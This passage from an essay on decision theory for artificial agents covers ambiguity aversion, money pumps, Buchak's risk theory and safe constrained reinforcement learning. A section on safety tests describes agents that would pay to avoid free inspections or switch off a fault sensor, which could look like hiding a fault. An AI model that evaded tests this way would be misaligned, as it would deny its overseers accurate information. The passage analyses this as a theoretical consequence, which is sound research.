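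The point about being free to change applies more strongly to an artificial agent than to a person, because a designer chooses the agent's updating rule and no craving drives it. But every other rule has a drawback too. A resolute agent lets prizes it can no longer win affect its choices, and an agent with a rectangular prior set no longer makes Ellsberg's choices about the urn. The designer therefore has to make the trade-off that Siniscalchi describes.

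### Are prior sets beliefs?

The third charge is that a prior set doesn't represent beliefs. In Savage's theory, an agent makes the same choices whether it plans for every piece of news in advance or waits, updates its probabilities and then chooses. The updating also depends only on facts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that these two properties entitle economists to call the probabilities beliefs. A prior set lacks one of them whichever way the agent updates it. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior, its later choices contradict its plans. If it drops the priors that would upset its plan, its "beliefs" depend on what it wanted to win.

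Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation of Ellsberg's choices. People who offer bets often know more about the odds than those who accept them, or can change the odds, so it is sensible to be wary of bets with unknown odds. Subjects may carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96 per cent of the subjects who could correctly combine the odds of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of those who couldn't were averse to it. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many subjects in so many countries make the same mistake, and points to experiments designed to rule it out. If the explanation is right, a designer should give the agent a model of the people it deals with, instead of a general distaste for unknown odds, which would also apply to things nobody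 is manipulating, such as the plant's valves.

In *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, Mukerji (2009) objects that many of these arguments do not apply to newer models, and that the critics undervalue what such models explain about the economy. The first objection matters more here, because explaining how people behave doesn't give a designer a reason to make an agent behave the same way. Recursive maxmin is one model that avoids aversion to information. With a rectangular prior set, the pessimist makes the same bet with or without the news, so it would pay nothing to avoid the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this approach because a theory of rational choice should not work only for convenient kinds of news, and learning that a ball is not yellow is nothing unusual.

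Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts much of the critique but wants to keep the set of priors. In his view, an agent facing ambiguity should have incomplete preferences, ranking one option above another only when it is better under every prior, and should update every prior by Bayes' rule. In the urn, with yellow paying 100, such an agent has no preference between betting on red and betting on black, either before the news or after "not yellow", so there is no plan for it to reverse. It also would not rather pay to stay ignorant and bet on black, because hearing the news and betting on black is better under every prior, and its later preferences still allow that bet.

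The agent must still choose, and Nehring argues that it should do so in the least arbitrary way. His example is a version of Pascal's wager in which many rival gods each demand exclusive worship. If a god exists, following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong one −11 and a secular life −10. If no god exists, any faith is worth −1 and a secular life 0. Each faith may look attractive on its own, because the agent cannot rule out that that faith's god exists. But the agent has no reason to favour one faith over another, so it might as well pick at random. With m faiths, a random choice is worth −11 + 20/m if one of the gods exists, which is less than −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. The secular life is then better whether or not a god exists. The argument doesn't apply if there is only one faith.

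The agent's choice therefore depends on which alternatives are available, and Nehring defends this as appropriate when the agent has no further grounds for calling one option better. If the agent insists on choosing consistently across different sets of options, it ends up with something like maxmin, which he calls "semi-rational". His reply is the best answer to the charge about beliefs, because the set of priors changes only with the evidence. But it succeeds by giving up ambiguity aversion as a separate taste, which is what the designer of a split agent wants to adjust.

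### Buchak on misleading evidence

An agent can have a reason to refuse evidence even when it knows all the odds. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that it can be rational to choose without gathering more evidence when the gains from good evidence do not make up for the risk of misleading evidence.

The pump shows how this can happen. Take an agent that follows Buchak's theory with the risk function r(p) = p². Without the test, it scores the pump at 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 and chooses the repair, worth 5. After a pass it would score the pump at 10 × 0.75² = 5.6 and install it, and after a failure it would repair. So if it looks, it faces a 0.3 chance of 10 units, a 0.6 chance of 5 and a 0.1 chance of nothing:

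- score with the test = 5 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.3² = 4.5

A sophisticated agent would therefore decline the test and pay up to half a unit to avoid it, although an expected-utility maximiser would gain a unit from it. The sophisticated agent would decline because there is a one-in-ten chance that the test will pass a pump that does not suit the valves.

A familiar objection is that someone could exploit such an agent by charging it money to withhold information. Ahmed and Salow collect several answers without endorsing them. Traders who know an agent's preferences that well hardly exist, and a person could avoid them. The agent also doesn't waste its money, because it knows it would not have stuck to its original choice after seeing the information. A more radical answer is that rationality governs what an agent does at each moment, not how its choices fit together over time. The answer about traders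 is weaker for an artificial agent, since other people may be able to inspect its preferences or run copies of it.

Ahmed and Salow also report Buchak's suggestion that refusing evidence seems wrong because it is irrational for someone trying to form accurate beliefs, even if it is sensible for someone trying to get good results. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that her own theory undermines this explanation, because if it is rational to avoid risk in the way her theory allows, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when accuracy is the only aim.

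Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's principle with a weaker one, Conditionality, under which a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent chooses from all the ways its action could depend on the answer, including not at all, so having this option can't make it worse off by its own standard. The agent need not learn the answer, because a machine could read the test result and carry out the plan. Buchak's agent would instruct the machine to repair the plant whatever the test showed, and the pessimist in the urn example would instruct it to bet on black. This agrees with Siniscalchi's view that such agents lack a way to commit to a plan and do not dislike information.

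### Offering the agent a safety test

When a choice involves only one value, the split agent behaves like an ordinary pessimist or optimist, so Siniscalchi's trade-off explains why it would pay to avoid free information in the urn example. But he also holds that rational preferences must be transitive and must not lead to strictly dominated choices. The split agent's preferences don't meet this condition, and that changes which tests it avoids.

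An agent that respects statewise dominance has no reason to avoid a free test that fully reveals the state. In every state, the test lets it pick the best available outcome, which is at least as good as what it would have got by choosing beforehand. The only information that ambiguity aversion makes such an agent avoid is partial, such as whether the ball is yellow.

The split agent may pay to avoid even a complete test, one that reveals the state. It scores prospect B (100 units of performance in state 1 and nothing in state 2) at 80 and prospect A (101 units of safety in state 1 and 1 in state 2) at 21, but it would choose A after the test. It would therefore give up as many as 59 units of performance to avoid the test. If it gave up all 59, it would end up with 41 units in state 1 and −59 in state 2, which is 60 fewer in each state than if it had taken the test.

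The value of commitment cannot justify this payment, because the agent is paying to commit itself to an outcome it ranks lower in every state. Buchak's argument does not justify it either, because an inspection that reveals the state cannot be misleading. Nehring's agent would avoid the mistake, because A has the higher expected total under every prior, but that agent has no separate attitudes to safety and performance.

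Letting the agent commit to a plan would not solve the problem. If a machine could read the inspection and carry out the agent's instructions, the split agent would choose to take B in state 1 and A in state 2, which it scores at 80.2, the highest of the four possible plans. It would accept the inspection on these terms, but in state 1 it would still get 100 units instead of 101.

The agent avoids only some safety tests. Suppose it can install the control software, which it scores at 6.8, or make a repair worth 5 units of safety. If a test will reveal the state, it can plan to install the software in state 1 and make the repair in state 2. It scores that plan at 10.8, so it would give up as many as 4 units for the test. A designer who checked the agent only on choices like this one would conclude that it welcomes safety tests.

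An ordinary pessimist would decline some partial safety tests. Suppose the plant has two shutdown procedures. The first works if the valves are in condition "red" or "yellow", and the second works if they are in condition "black" or "yellow", with the same chances as in the urn. A sensor can report whether the condition is yellow. Without a report, the pessimist prefers the second procedure, which has a known two-thirds chance of working. After a report of "not yellow", it would use the first procedure instead, so it would rather switch the sensor off. An engineer could see this as an attempt to hide a fault.

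The engineer could make tests compulsory, but the effect would depend on the agent. A compulsory sensor reading leaves the pessimist with a plan it scores at 33 instead of 67, and it would do better by its own standard if it could commit to a procedure in advance. A compulsory inspection makes the split agent choose A instead of B, which leaves it one unit better off in each state.

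## Can a trader lead the agent into a sure loss?

The split agent can lose units by its own choice, as when it gives some up to avoid an inspection. A trader can also take units from it with two trades. The agent accepts each one willingly, but together they leave it worse off in every state. Philosophers call an agent that a trader can exploit this way a money pump.

The usual example involves circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a dean offering a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate will accept a much lower rank for much more money, but prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is small. Starting with the full professorship, the candidate pays $20 to become an assistant professor, $20 more to become an associate professor and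 another $20 to become a full professor again, ending up with the original contract and $60 less.

This scheme would not work on the split agent, because the agent ranks every prospect by a single score. Each trade it accepts raises that score, so it cannot return to its starting point with less. But news can change the scores between trades.

### The two trades

Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 100 units of safety in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and it scores this bet at 20. An inspection will soon reveal the state.

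1. *Before the inspection*, the trader offers a bet that pays 100 units of performance in state 1. The price is the safety bet plus a sure 50 units of performance. The agent scores the new bet at 80, or 30 after the fee, so it accepts.
2. *After the inspection*, the trader offers to swap the bets back and add one unit of performance. Now that the agent knows the state, it considers the two bets equally good, so the extra unit persuades it to accept.

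The agent has its original bet back and 49 fewer units of performance, whatever the state. The trader has gained those 49 units without risk. The trader needed to know the agent's preferences, but nothing about the valves that the agent didn't also know. This matters because, as Gustafsson points out, losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

The trader could have charged almost 60 units for the first swap. The milder split agents would pay less: up to 30 units with α-weights of ¾ and ¼, about 16 with the square-root and square functions, and 50 with the two risk functions. The trader could start again with a new batch of valves.

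The agent makes its loss on the first trade, which leaves it with 50 units in state 1 and −50 in state 2 when it could have had 100 and 0. The second trade returns one unit and makes the loss harder to dispute. The agent ends up with the same bet and less performance, so showing that it is worse off doesn't require an exchange rate between safety and performance.

### A pump against the ordinary pessimist

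An agent that applies maxmin overall scores both of these bets at 20, so it would pay nothing for the first swap. But a trader can exploit its change of mind in the three-colour urn example. Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 100 units on red or yellow, which it scores at 33.

1. *Before the announcement*, it pays 30 units to swap this for a bet on black or yellow. It scores the new bet at 67, or 37 after the fee.
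2. *If it hears "not yellow"*, it pays another 30 units to swap back, because it now scores a bet on red at 33 and a bet on black at 0. If it hears "yellow", both bets pay 100 and the trading stops.

| Ball | Units if it refuses to trade | Units if it trades | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Black | 0 | −60 | 60 |
| Yellow | 100 | 70 | 30 |

So a trader can also lead an ordinary pessimist into a sure loss, but the pessimist can escape in ways that the split agent cannot.

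### Foresight and resolve

Both sequences work on a naive agent. The next table shows how naive, sophisticated and resolute agents do, relative to refusing every trade, if they know about all the offers in advance.

| Way of choosing | Split agent (states 1 and 2) | Pessimist (red, black and yellow) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −49 and −49 | −60, −60 and −30 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses to trade | Refuses to trade |
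| Resolute | −50 and −49 | −130, +70 and −30 |

The sophisticated agents foresee the second trade. The split agent scores the whole sequence at −29 and the pessimist at −27, so both refuse the first offer.

The resolute pessimist pays 30 units for the bet on black or yellow and keeps it. It does worse if the ball is red or yellow but better if the ball is black, so it has not accepted a sure loss. The resolute split agent pays 50 units for the performance bet and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, where both bets are worthless, its plan allows it to take the trader's extra unit. It still ends up about 50 units worse off in each state.

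Foresight protects the split agent only if it expects a second offer. If the trader offers only the first swap, the sophisticated agent accepts, because 30 is more than 20, and loses 50 units in every state. Neither foresight nor resolve can prevent this, because the agent makes only one choice. The ordinary pessimist would refuse the swap, because overall maxmin never violates statewise dominance.

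### Paying the trader to go away

Some money pumps work because the agent has foresight. In Gustafsson's version, the trader first offers to leave in exchange for a payment, and makes further offers only if the agent refuses. The agent pays because it expects to do worse otherwise.

Suppose the split agent already holds the performance bet, which it scores at 80. The trader says that after the inspection it will offer to swap this bet for the safety bet plus one unit of safety. The sophisticated agent knows that it will accept, and today it scores the result at only 21. If the trader offers to leave now for 50 units, the agent pays, since that leaves it with a score of 30. It could have kept the bet for free by refusing the later offer. A naive or resolute agent would not pay the trader to leave. The naive agent would wait and accept the swap, and the resolute agent would wait and refuse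 it in state 1.

Gustafsson also constructs a pump of this kind against anyone with Ellsberg's preferences. In the urn case, the pessimist might hold a package that gives it one bet if a fair coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. After the toss, the trader will offer 30 units in exchange for whichever bet the pessimist has.

| Coin | Bet in the package | Score | Bet on offer | Score before the fee |
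|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red or yellow | 33 | Black or yellow | 67 |
| Tails | Black | 0 | Red | 33 |

The pessimist will pay a fee of 30 units to exchange its package for the bet on offer, whichever way the coin lands. But before the toss, the package and the pair of bets on offer each have a known one-half chance of winning, whatever the mix of balls, so the pessimist values each at 50. It therefore expects to exchange a package worth 50 for bets worth 20 after the fee. If the trader offers to leave for 20 units, the pessimist pays, and ends up 20 units worse off in every state than if it had refused every offer.

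The pessimist can avoid this if it is resolute, by keeping its package and refusing to trade after the toss. Alternatively, its designer can give it a prior set that is rectangular for the coin toss, which allows the mix of balls to differ after heads and after tails. It then scores its own package at 17 before the toss and the other at 50, so it pays 30 units for the swap without changing its mind. It has not been pumped in Gustafsson's sense, but it has paid to replace one even chance of winning with another.

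The split agent's prior set is already rectangular for the inspection, so requiring rectangularity does not help it. Resolve would stop it from paying the trader to leave, but would not prevent the loss on the first swap.

### Is resolve a good defence?

Gustafsson's arguments assume consequentialism, which defenders of resolute choice reject. He distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and finds none a convincing reply to money pumps.

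In the simplest version, the agent follows the plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against a preference that already takes account of everything the agent cares about. The agent had a reason to adopt the plan when the alternatives were worse, but it now has an alternative that it prefers. In another version, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. Gustafsson replies that if an agent must change its preferences to escape a money pump, this counts against its original preferences.

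An agent could instead care about keeping its plans, or about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs. By the time the agent chooses, the cheaper option is gone, so he sees no reason for the agent to care that it once had that option. In a weaker version, the agent keeps to a plan only when it doesn't prefer to abandon it, but this doesn't help in the examples above, where the agent does prefer to abandon its plan.

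In the version most relevant to artificial agents, an agent that adopts a plan cannot deviate from it. Gustafsson objects that people can still break their plans, and that binding oneself would be an extra option that the original decision does not include. A trader could also make that option expensive. The first objection does not apply to a machine whose designer built in the restriction before any trader appeared. Such a machine could keep to the pessimist's plans and avoid the pessimist's sure losses. But Gustafsson's argument is about which preferences are rational, and a designer who has to stop an agent from acting on its preferences has not shown that those preferences are rational.

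### Buchak and her critics

Buchak's theory has faced similar objections, although it gives the agent exact probabilities. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) discusses an example by the philosopher James Joyce, in which Jacob values money in proportion to its amount and uses the risk function r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers to sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. A second bookmaker offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Considering each offer alone, Jacob would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and sell it for at least 51 cents, so he refuses both offers and misses a certain profit of 40 cents.

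Buchak replies that if Jacob knows about both offers, he should compare whole plans rather than consider each offer alone. Only buying or only selling scores −1 cent, doing neither scores 0, and doing both scores 40 cents, so he does both. She argues that if he doesn't know the second offer is coming, missing the profit does not show that he is irrational, because he never knowingly turns it down.

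Her reply is persuasive for Jacob, but it would not help the split agent. Jacob recognises the better plan once he considers the offers together. The split agent considers its whole holding at the first trade and still chooses the option that is 50 units worse in every state. Gustafsson gives a further reason to treat the cases differently. He considers an endless series of trades that each bring in more money, but anyone who never stops trading must return it all and pay a penalty. Even an expected-utility maximiser gives up some sure benefit here, wherever it stops. He therefore considers it irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, but not merely to miss a sure gain.

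Briggs raises a stronger objection in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), arguing that violating this principle can lead an agent to adopt a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in every state. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), Buchak holds that her agents are rational over time whether they are sophisticated or resolute, and reports that Briggs denies that sophisticated choice vindicates them.

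The controller that would pay to avoid a free equipment test supports Briggs's point. It scored having the test at 4.5 and repairing without it at 5. If it pays 0.4 units to avoid the test, it gets 4.6 in every state, but it could have had the test, ignored the result, repaired anyway and got 5. A resolute controller would do that, so Buchak's defence is more convincing for resolute agents than for sophisticated ones.

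In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory allows. He describes outcomes more finely, so that an outcome's value can depend on the gamble that produced it. Buchak objects that the resulting values make little sense. In one case, a gamble's worst and best outcomes have ordinary utilities of 3 and 6, but after redescription the worst has a value of 5.1 and the best 2.4. Subtracting 3 from every ordinary utility before redescription changes no preference, but it reverses the order of the redescribed values, giving the worst outcome 0 and the best 1.2.

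The same method could make the split agent look coherent, by treating 100 units of performance from a gamble as different from 100 units received for certain. But if there were no limit on such distinctions, any behaviour would count as coherent. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Under that test, the designer would have to explain why an agent that values safety and performance equally should care which gamble they came from.

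Pettigrew also argues that an expected-utility maximiser makes better estimates of what its options will turn out to be worth. Buchak illustrates this with a choice between a bet that pays 100 units on heads, a bet that pays 100 on tails and a sure 50. An expected-utility maximiser values all three at 50, while her agent values the two bets at 25 each. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second. Buchak points out that although her agent's estimates are worse in every state, they do not lead it to choose an option that is worse in every state. This defence does not cover the split agent, which does choose such options.

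### Does caution survive when choices are combined?

In reply to Joyce, Buchak has the agent judge its bets together, but combining bets also reduces the effect of its caution. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 100 units scores 25. Two such independent bets score 62.5 together, or about 31 each, and a hundred score about 47 each, close to each bet's expected value of 50.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that this problem is general. Under common assumptions about choice over time, rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action, and Buchak's theory then recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. If we relax those assumptions, Thoma argues, we can no longer say that the theory describes a steady attitude to risk.

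The problem is less serious for maxmin. A hundred bets on valves of the same type still score 20 each, because the lowest chance in the prior set applies to all of them. Repetition averages out the luck of individual bets but does not remove the agent's uncertainty about the odds.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, raise a related difficulty. Buchak's theory applies to final outcomes, but a sum of money is a gamble over what it will bring. Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that the utility of each varies around its average in a bell curve. According to Buchak's account of their results, if the standard deviation is 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produces the choices in Allais's puzzle. Buchak replies that the distributions may be lopsided, because wealth makes the worst lives less likely, and that people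 in thought experiments take the prizes at face value. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

So an agent's caution can depend on how finely it describes outcomes. If the plant controller applies a risk function to "100 units of safety" when that number is only a forecast of what will happen to the workers, it may choose differently than if it considered the possible injuries directly.

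### What money pumps prove

Theorists disagree about whether a loss over several trades can show that preferences are irrational. According to Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi accepted practical arguments for irrationality only when they concern choices made at one time. Rabinowicz disputes this restriction. If Levi was right, money pumps don't show that the ordinary pessimist is irrational, because it never chooses a dominated prospect when it decides everything at once. But the split agent fails even Levi's test, because its first trade alone leaves it worse off in every state.

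Some writers on AI safety have drawn a much broader conclusion from these arguments. They hold that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or else be liable to choose dominated strategies (ones that are worse by its own standards). The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Savage's theorem, for example, doesn't cover what happens to an agent that violates its axioms. Dutch book arguments, which show how to construct bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can already rank its options completely and consistently.

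Money-pump arguments link violating the axioms to losses, but Thornley stresses that they depend on assumptions that could be false. For example, an agent with incomplete preferences can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that if the agent knows what offers are coming and plans ahead, this policy protects it from money pumps that exploit the gaps in its preferences, without requiring it to act against any preference.

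This policy would not help the split agent, which has no such gaps. After the first trade in state 1, it can keep 50 units or swap back and have 51. Both are worse than the 100 units it turned down, so the policy would forbid both. The case against the split agent relies only on the agent's scores and its exchange rate between safety and performance, not on a general theorem.

Commenters on Thornley's essay objected that he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One added that a very capable system could violate the axioms in some trivial matter that never came up, and that this would hardly affect the case for treating it as an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley answered that whether the relevant situations will arise is a separate question from whether people's claims about the theorems are true.

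### Are such traders rare?

Gustafsson thinks it does not matter how often an agent will meet a trader who can exploit it. In his view, an agent's rationality cannot depend on which situations it happens to face, so preferences that would force it to act irrationally in even one possible situation are irrational in all situations.

In practice, a trader can run the two-trade sequence only if they know the agent's attitudes, want to exploit them and can supply both bets. Removing the weakness also takes effort that a designer might better use elsewhere, since even a perfectly coherent agent can fall for false information or give in to threats. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet many survive in competitive markets. Competition may therefore push AI systems to avoid only the money pumps they are likely to meet.

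This defence is reasonable for the ordinary pessimist, which suffers a sure loss only if someone arranges the right offers around the right piece of news. It is weaker for the split agent, which can suffer a sure loss without anyone planning it. Suppose two suppliers who know nothing about the agent each sell an upgrade that works only if the valves are suitable. One upgrade brings 100 units of safety and is free. The other brings 100 units of performance and costs 50. The split agent buys the second and ends up 50 units worse off than it would have been with the first, whether or not the valves are suitable.

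## How do existing learning systems combine optimism about reward with caution about harm?

The split agent is optimistic about performance every time it makes a choice, even when it is paying for the worse of two upgrades. Learning algorithms like Kitamura and colleagues' resemble it, but they use optimism to decide what to try next, and their optimism decreases as they learn.

### A limit on expected harm

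Most of these algorithms work on a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent sees what situation it is in and picks an action. The situation and the action together determine the reward, the cost and the chances of each possible next situation. (Engineers call the situation a "state", but it is not a state of the world in Savage's sense.) A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the agent looks for the policy that solves this problem:

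- maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

Suppose a controller is rewarded for a plant's output but must keep the chance of a leak at or below 1 per cent a day. Running the plant fast produces 10 units a day with a 2 per cent chance of a leak, and running it slowly produces 6 units with no chance of a leak. The best policy is to toss a coin for the speed each morning, which produces 8 units a day on average. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE* that the best policy for such a problem may have to be random, and that the usual method of working backwards one situation at a time does not directly apply.

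An agent needs optimism or pessimism only if it doesn't know all the chances. A learning agent has to estimate them, so it considers a set of plausible models that each give different chances for what happens next. This set serves as the prior set, and it shrinks as the agent gets more data.

Optimism keeps the agent from giving up on a good option too soon. Suppose the controller tries a new setting once and gets only 4 units. If it relied on that result, it would go back to running slowly for 6 units and never find out whether the new setting usually does better. An optimistic controller adds a margin of error to the average, here 4 units divided by the square root of the number of trials. After one trial, it values the new setting at 8 and tries it again. If the average stays at 4, the optimistic estimate falls below 6 after five trials and the controller drops the setting.

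Optimism about leaks would be dangerous, because a policy could stay within the limit in an optimistic model but exceed it in reality. The controller therefore adds the margin of error to its estimate of the chance of a leak. If it estimates the new setting's chance of a leak at 0.6 per cent, with a margin of 0.5 percentage points, it plans as if the chance were 1.1 per cent. It can still use the setting on ten days out of 11 and run slowly on the other, and what it learns on those ten days reduces the margin.

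### Three early algorithms

Three algorithms from 2020 to 2022 show how this approach developed. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, kept optimism and pessimism in separate stages. In one of their examples, a Mars rover has to discover hazards after it lands. The rover starts from a few places known to be safe and gradually extends this region. It adds a new place only if it can get back from there and if the lowest plausible safety of a nearby place, minus the most that safety could fall over the distance between them, still meets a threshold. Once the region is large enough, the rover stays inside it and pursues the highest plausible reward.

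To decide when to stop extending the region, the rover can compute its best plan on the assumption that rewards take their highest plausible values outside the region and their lowest inside. If that plan stays inside, the rover has no reason to explore further. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe place and behaves almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps.

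The second algorithm, DOPE, is optimistic and pessimistic at the same time. It divides learning into episodes of H steps and starts with a baseline policy that its designer knows to be safe. Let m₁ be the margin of error in an estimated reward or cost, m₂ the total margin in the estimated chances of what happens next, and b the baseline policy's expected cost. Written for a reward to maximise, DOPE plans with these figures:

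- cost = estimated cost + m₁ + H × m₂
- reward = estimated reward + [H ÷ (limit − b)] × (3m₁ + H × m₂)

Both margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of trials. DOPE then chooses a policy and a plausible model together to maximise the total of these rewards while keeping the total of these costs within the limit. Unlike the split agent, it uses the same model for both totals. That model may underestimate harm, but Bura and colleagues prove that the extra cost in the first formula compensates for this.

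They measure success by regret, the total reward that the algorithm loses compared with the best policy that respects the limit. After K episodes with S situations and A actions, DOPE's regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of

- S × H³ × √(A × K) ÷ (limit − b)

leaving out logarithms. A hundred times as many episodes therefore allow only ten times as much regret. With high probability, every policy that DOPE uses along the way also respects the limit. The limit applies to expected cost, so an unlucky episode can still exceed it.

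Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a simulated base station that streams media to a device. The station had to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using its fast service for no more than half the steps on average. An algorithm that was only optimistic broke the limit repeatedly. An earlier algorithm that combined a reward bonus with pessimism about cost stayed within the limit, but kept using its baseline policy long after DOPE had switched to better ones. DOPE did better because it was also optimistic in choosing its model, which offset some of its caution.

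As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, brought the approach to simulated robots that see only camera images. Their algorithm, LAMBDA, solves this problem:

- maximise the highest expected reward over plausible models, subject to the highest expected cost over plausible models ≤ limit

LAMBDA trains a neural network to predict what the robot will see, and draws several versions of it that all fit the data. It simulates the same policy in each version, then takes the largest reward and the greatest harm it finds. These may come from different versions, so LAMBDA, like the split agent, can use one version to forecast reward and another to forecast harm.

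On six tasks from Safety-Gym, a standard set of tests in which robots must reach goals without hitting obstacles, LAMBDA was the only algorithm tested that finished training within the safety limit every time. It failed to learn one task, pushing a box to a target, which As and colleagues attributed to the robot's restricted view. When they replaced the highest estimates with averages over five models, the resulting policies were less safe and less successful. LAMBDA can still break the safety limits during training, so it lacks the protection that DOPE gives at that stage.

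### Pessimism about everything

An agent can also apply one attitude to everything it values. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a single reward and no separate cost. The agent collects models, starting with the most likely, until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95 per cent. It then applies overall maxmin to those models to choose its policy, as the ordinary pessimist does in the plant.

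A pessimistic agent would hardly explore on its own, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose for it, most often when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. This is because the agent considers a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. The agent cannot distinguish this model from the truth until the event happens.

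The agent stays cautious about things nobody has tried, and this caution applies to welcome events as well as harmful ones. Cohen and Hutter write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty". A designer who wants bold performance would have to rely on the mentor for it. The agent is also an idealisation, because its calculations are feasible only when it considers very simple models.

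### Hopeful about the unknown, cautious about chance

Caution can also prevent an agent from finding the safest way to do its task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a maze that has two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2 units, or 20 if a guard is there. The long route always costs 4 units and brings less reward. The limit is 5 units. If the guard is there 15 per cent of the time, the short route costs 4.7 units on average, which would satisfy a limit on average cost. But McCarthy and colleagues apply the limit to the average cost in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which is 20 for the short route, so the agent should take the long one.

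An existing risk-averse algorithm often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think it explored too little and overestimated the cost of the long route. Their own algorithm, ORAC, explores by looking for actions with a high value of

- upper estimate of reward − weight × lower estimate of worst-case cost

ORAC trains several networks to predict rewards and costs, and uses the disagreement between them as its margin of error. The weight rises when the lower estimate of cost exceeds the limit and falls when that estimate is below the limit. This formula makes ORAC optimistic about cost as well as reward. It remains cautious about the guard, who appears by chance, but it assumes low costs for actions it knows little about. In the terms of the plant example, it is risk-averse about safety but optimistic about ambiguity, whereas the split agent's designer wanted that agent to assume the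 worst about unknown dangers.

| Chance of a guard | Algorithm | Runs that found the long route | Average training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Existing risk-averse algorithm | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | Existing risk-averse algorithm | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

Each figure comes from ten runs, with a failed run counted as 500,000 steps. In a simulated building that sometimes lost power, ORAC also earned more reward than the older algorithm while staying within the limit. During power cuts, the temperature was outside the comfortable range 65 per cent of the time with ORAC and 70 per cent with the older algorithm. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the differences in reward were small compared with the variation between runs, so the maze is the best evidence that optimism helps.

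ORAC uses its optimism only to pick actions during training. It learns a separate policy for later use and steadily reduces the effect of the optimism to zero by the end of training. Like LAMBDA, it doesn't guarantee safety while learning.

### Planning for an adversary

The algorithms above assume that only the agent's actions and chance affect the outcome. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add an adversary, which stands for anyone or anything else that can interfere. In their example, a self-driving car merges into a busy lane and the other drivers react to it. Among policies that keep safety above a threshold b against the worst adversary, the car should choose the one with the highest reward against the worst adversary.

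The adversary that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for safety. A driver who refuses to let the car in delays it, for example, while one who lets it in and then brakes endangers it. The usual method of adding reward and safety into one score fails here, because no single adversary need produce both worst cases. Ganguly and colleagues therefore solve a substitute problem:

- maximise, over policies, the lowest value over adversaries of [expected reward − λ × (shortfall of expected safety below b)]

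The shortfall is zero when safety is at least b, and λ is a large penalty. The adversary now minimises one combined score, much as the overall pessimist in the plant adds safety and performance before looking for the worst distribution.

The RHC-UCRL algorithm learns to predict the next situation with a margin of error. Its optimistic estimate calculates what would happen if every prediction were wrong in the agent's favour, within that margin, and its pessimistic estimate does the reverse. The agent chooses its policy using optimistic estimates of both reward and safety, while still expecting an adversary to oppose it. The algorithm then chooses the adversary using pessimistic estimates of both, and runs the two against each other to collect data. The agent's attitudes therefore depend on the source of uncertainty, as in the source-based designs. For both reward and safety, it is optimistic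 about its own prediction errors and pessimistic about what others will do.

Ganguly and colleagues prove two bounds that hold with high probability. One limits regret, and the other limits the total shortfall in safety against the adversaries that the algorithm actually ran. An extra-safe episode cannot make up for an unsafe one. After T episodes of H steps, both bounds are proportional to

- (β × C)^H × H^1.5 × √(T × Γ)

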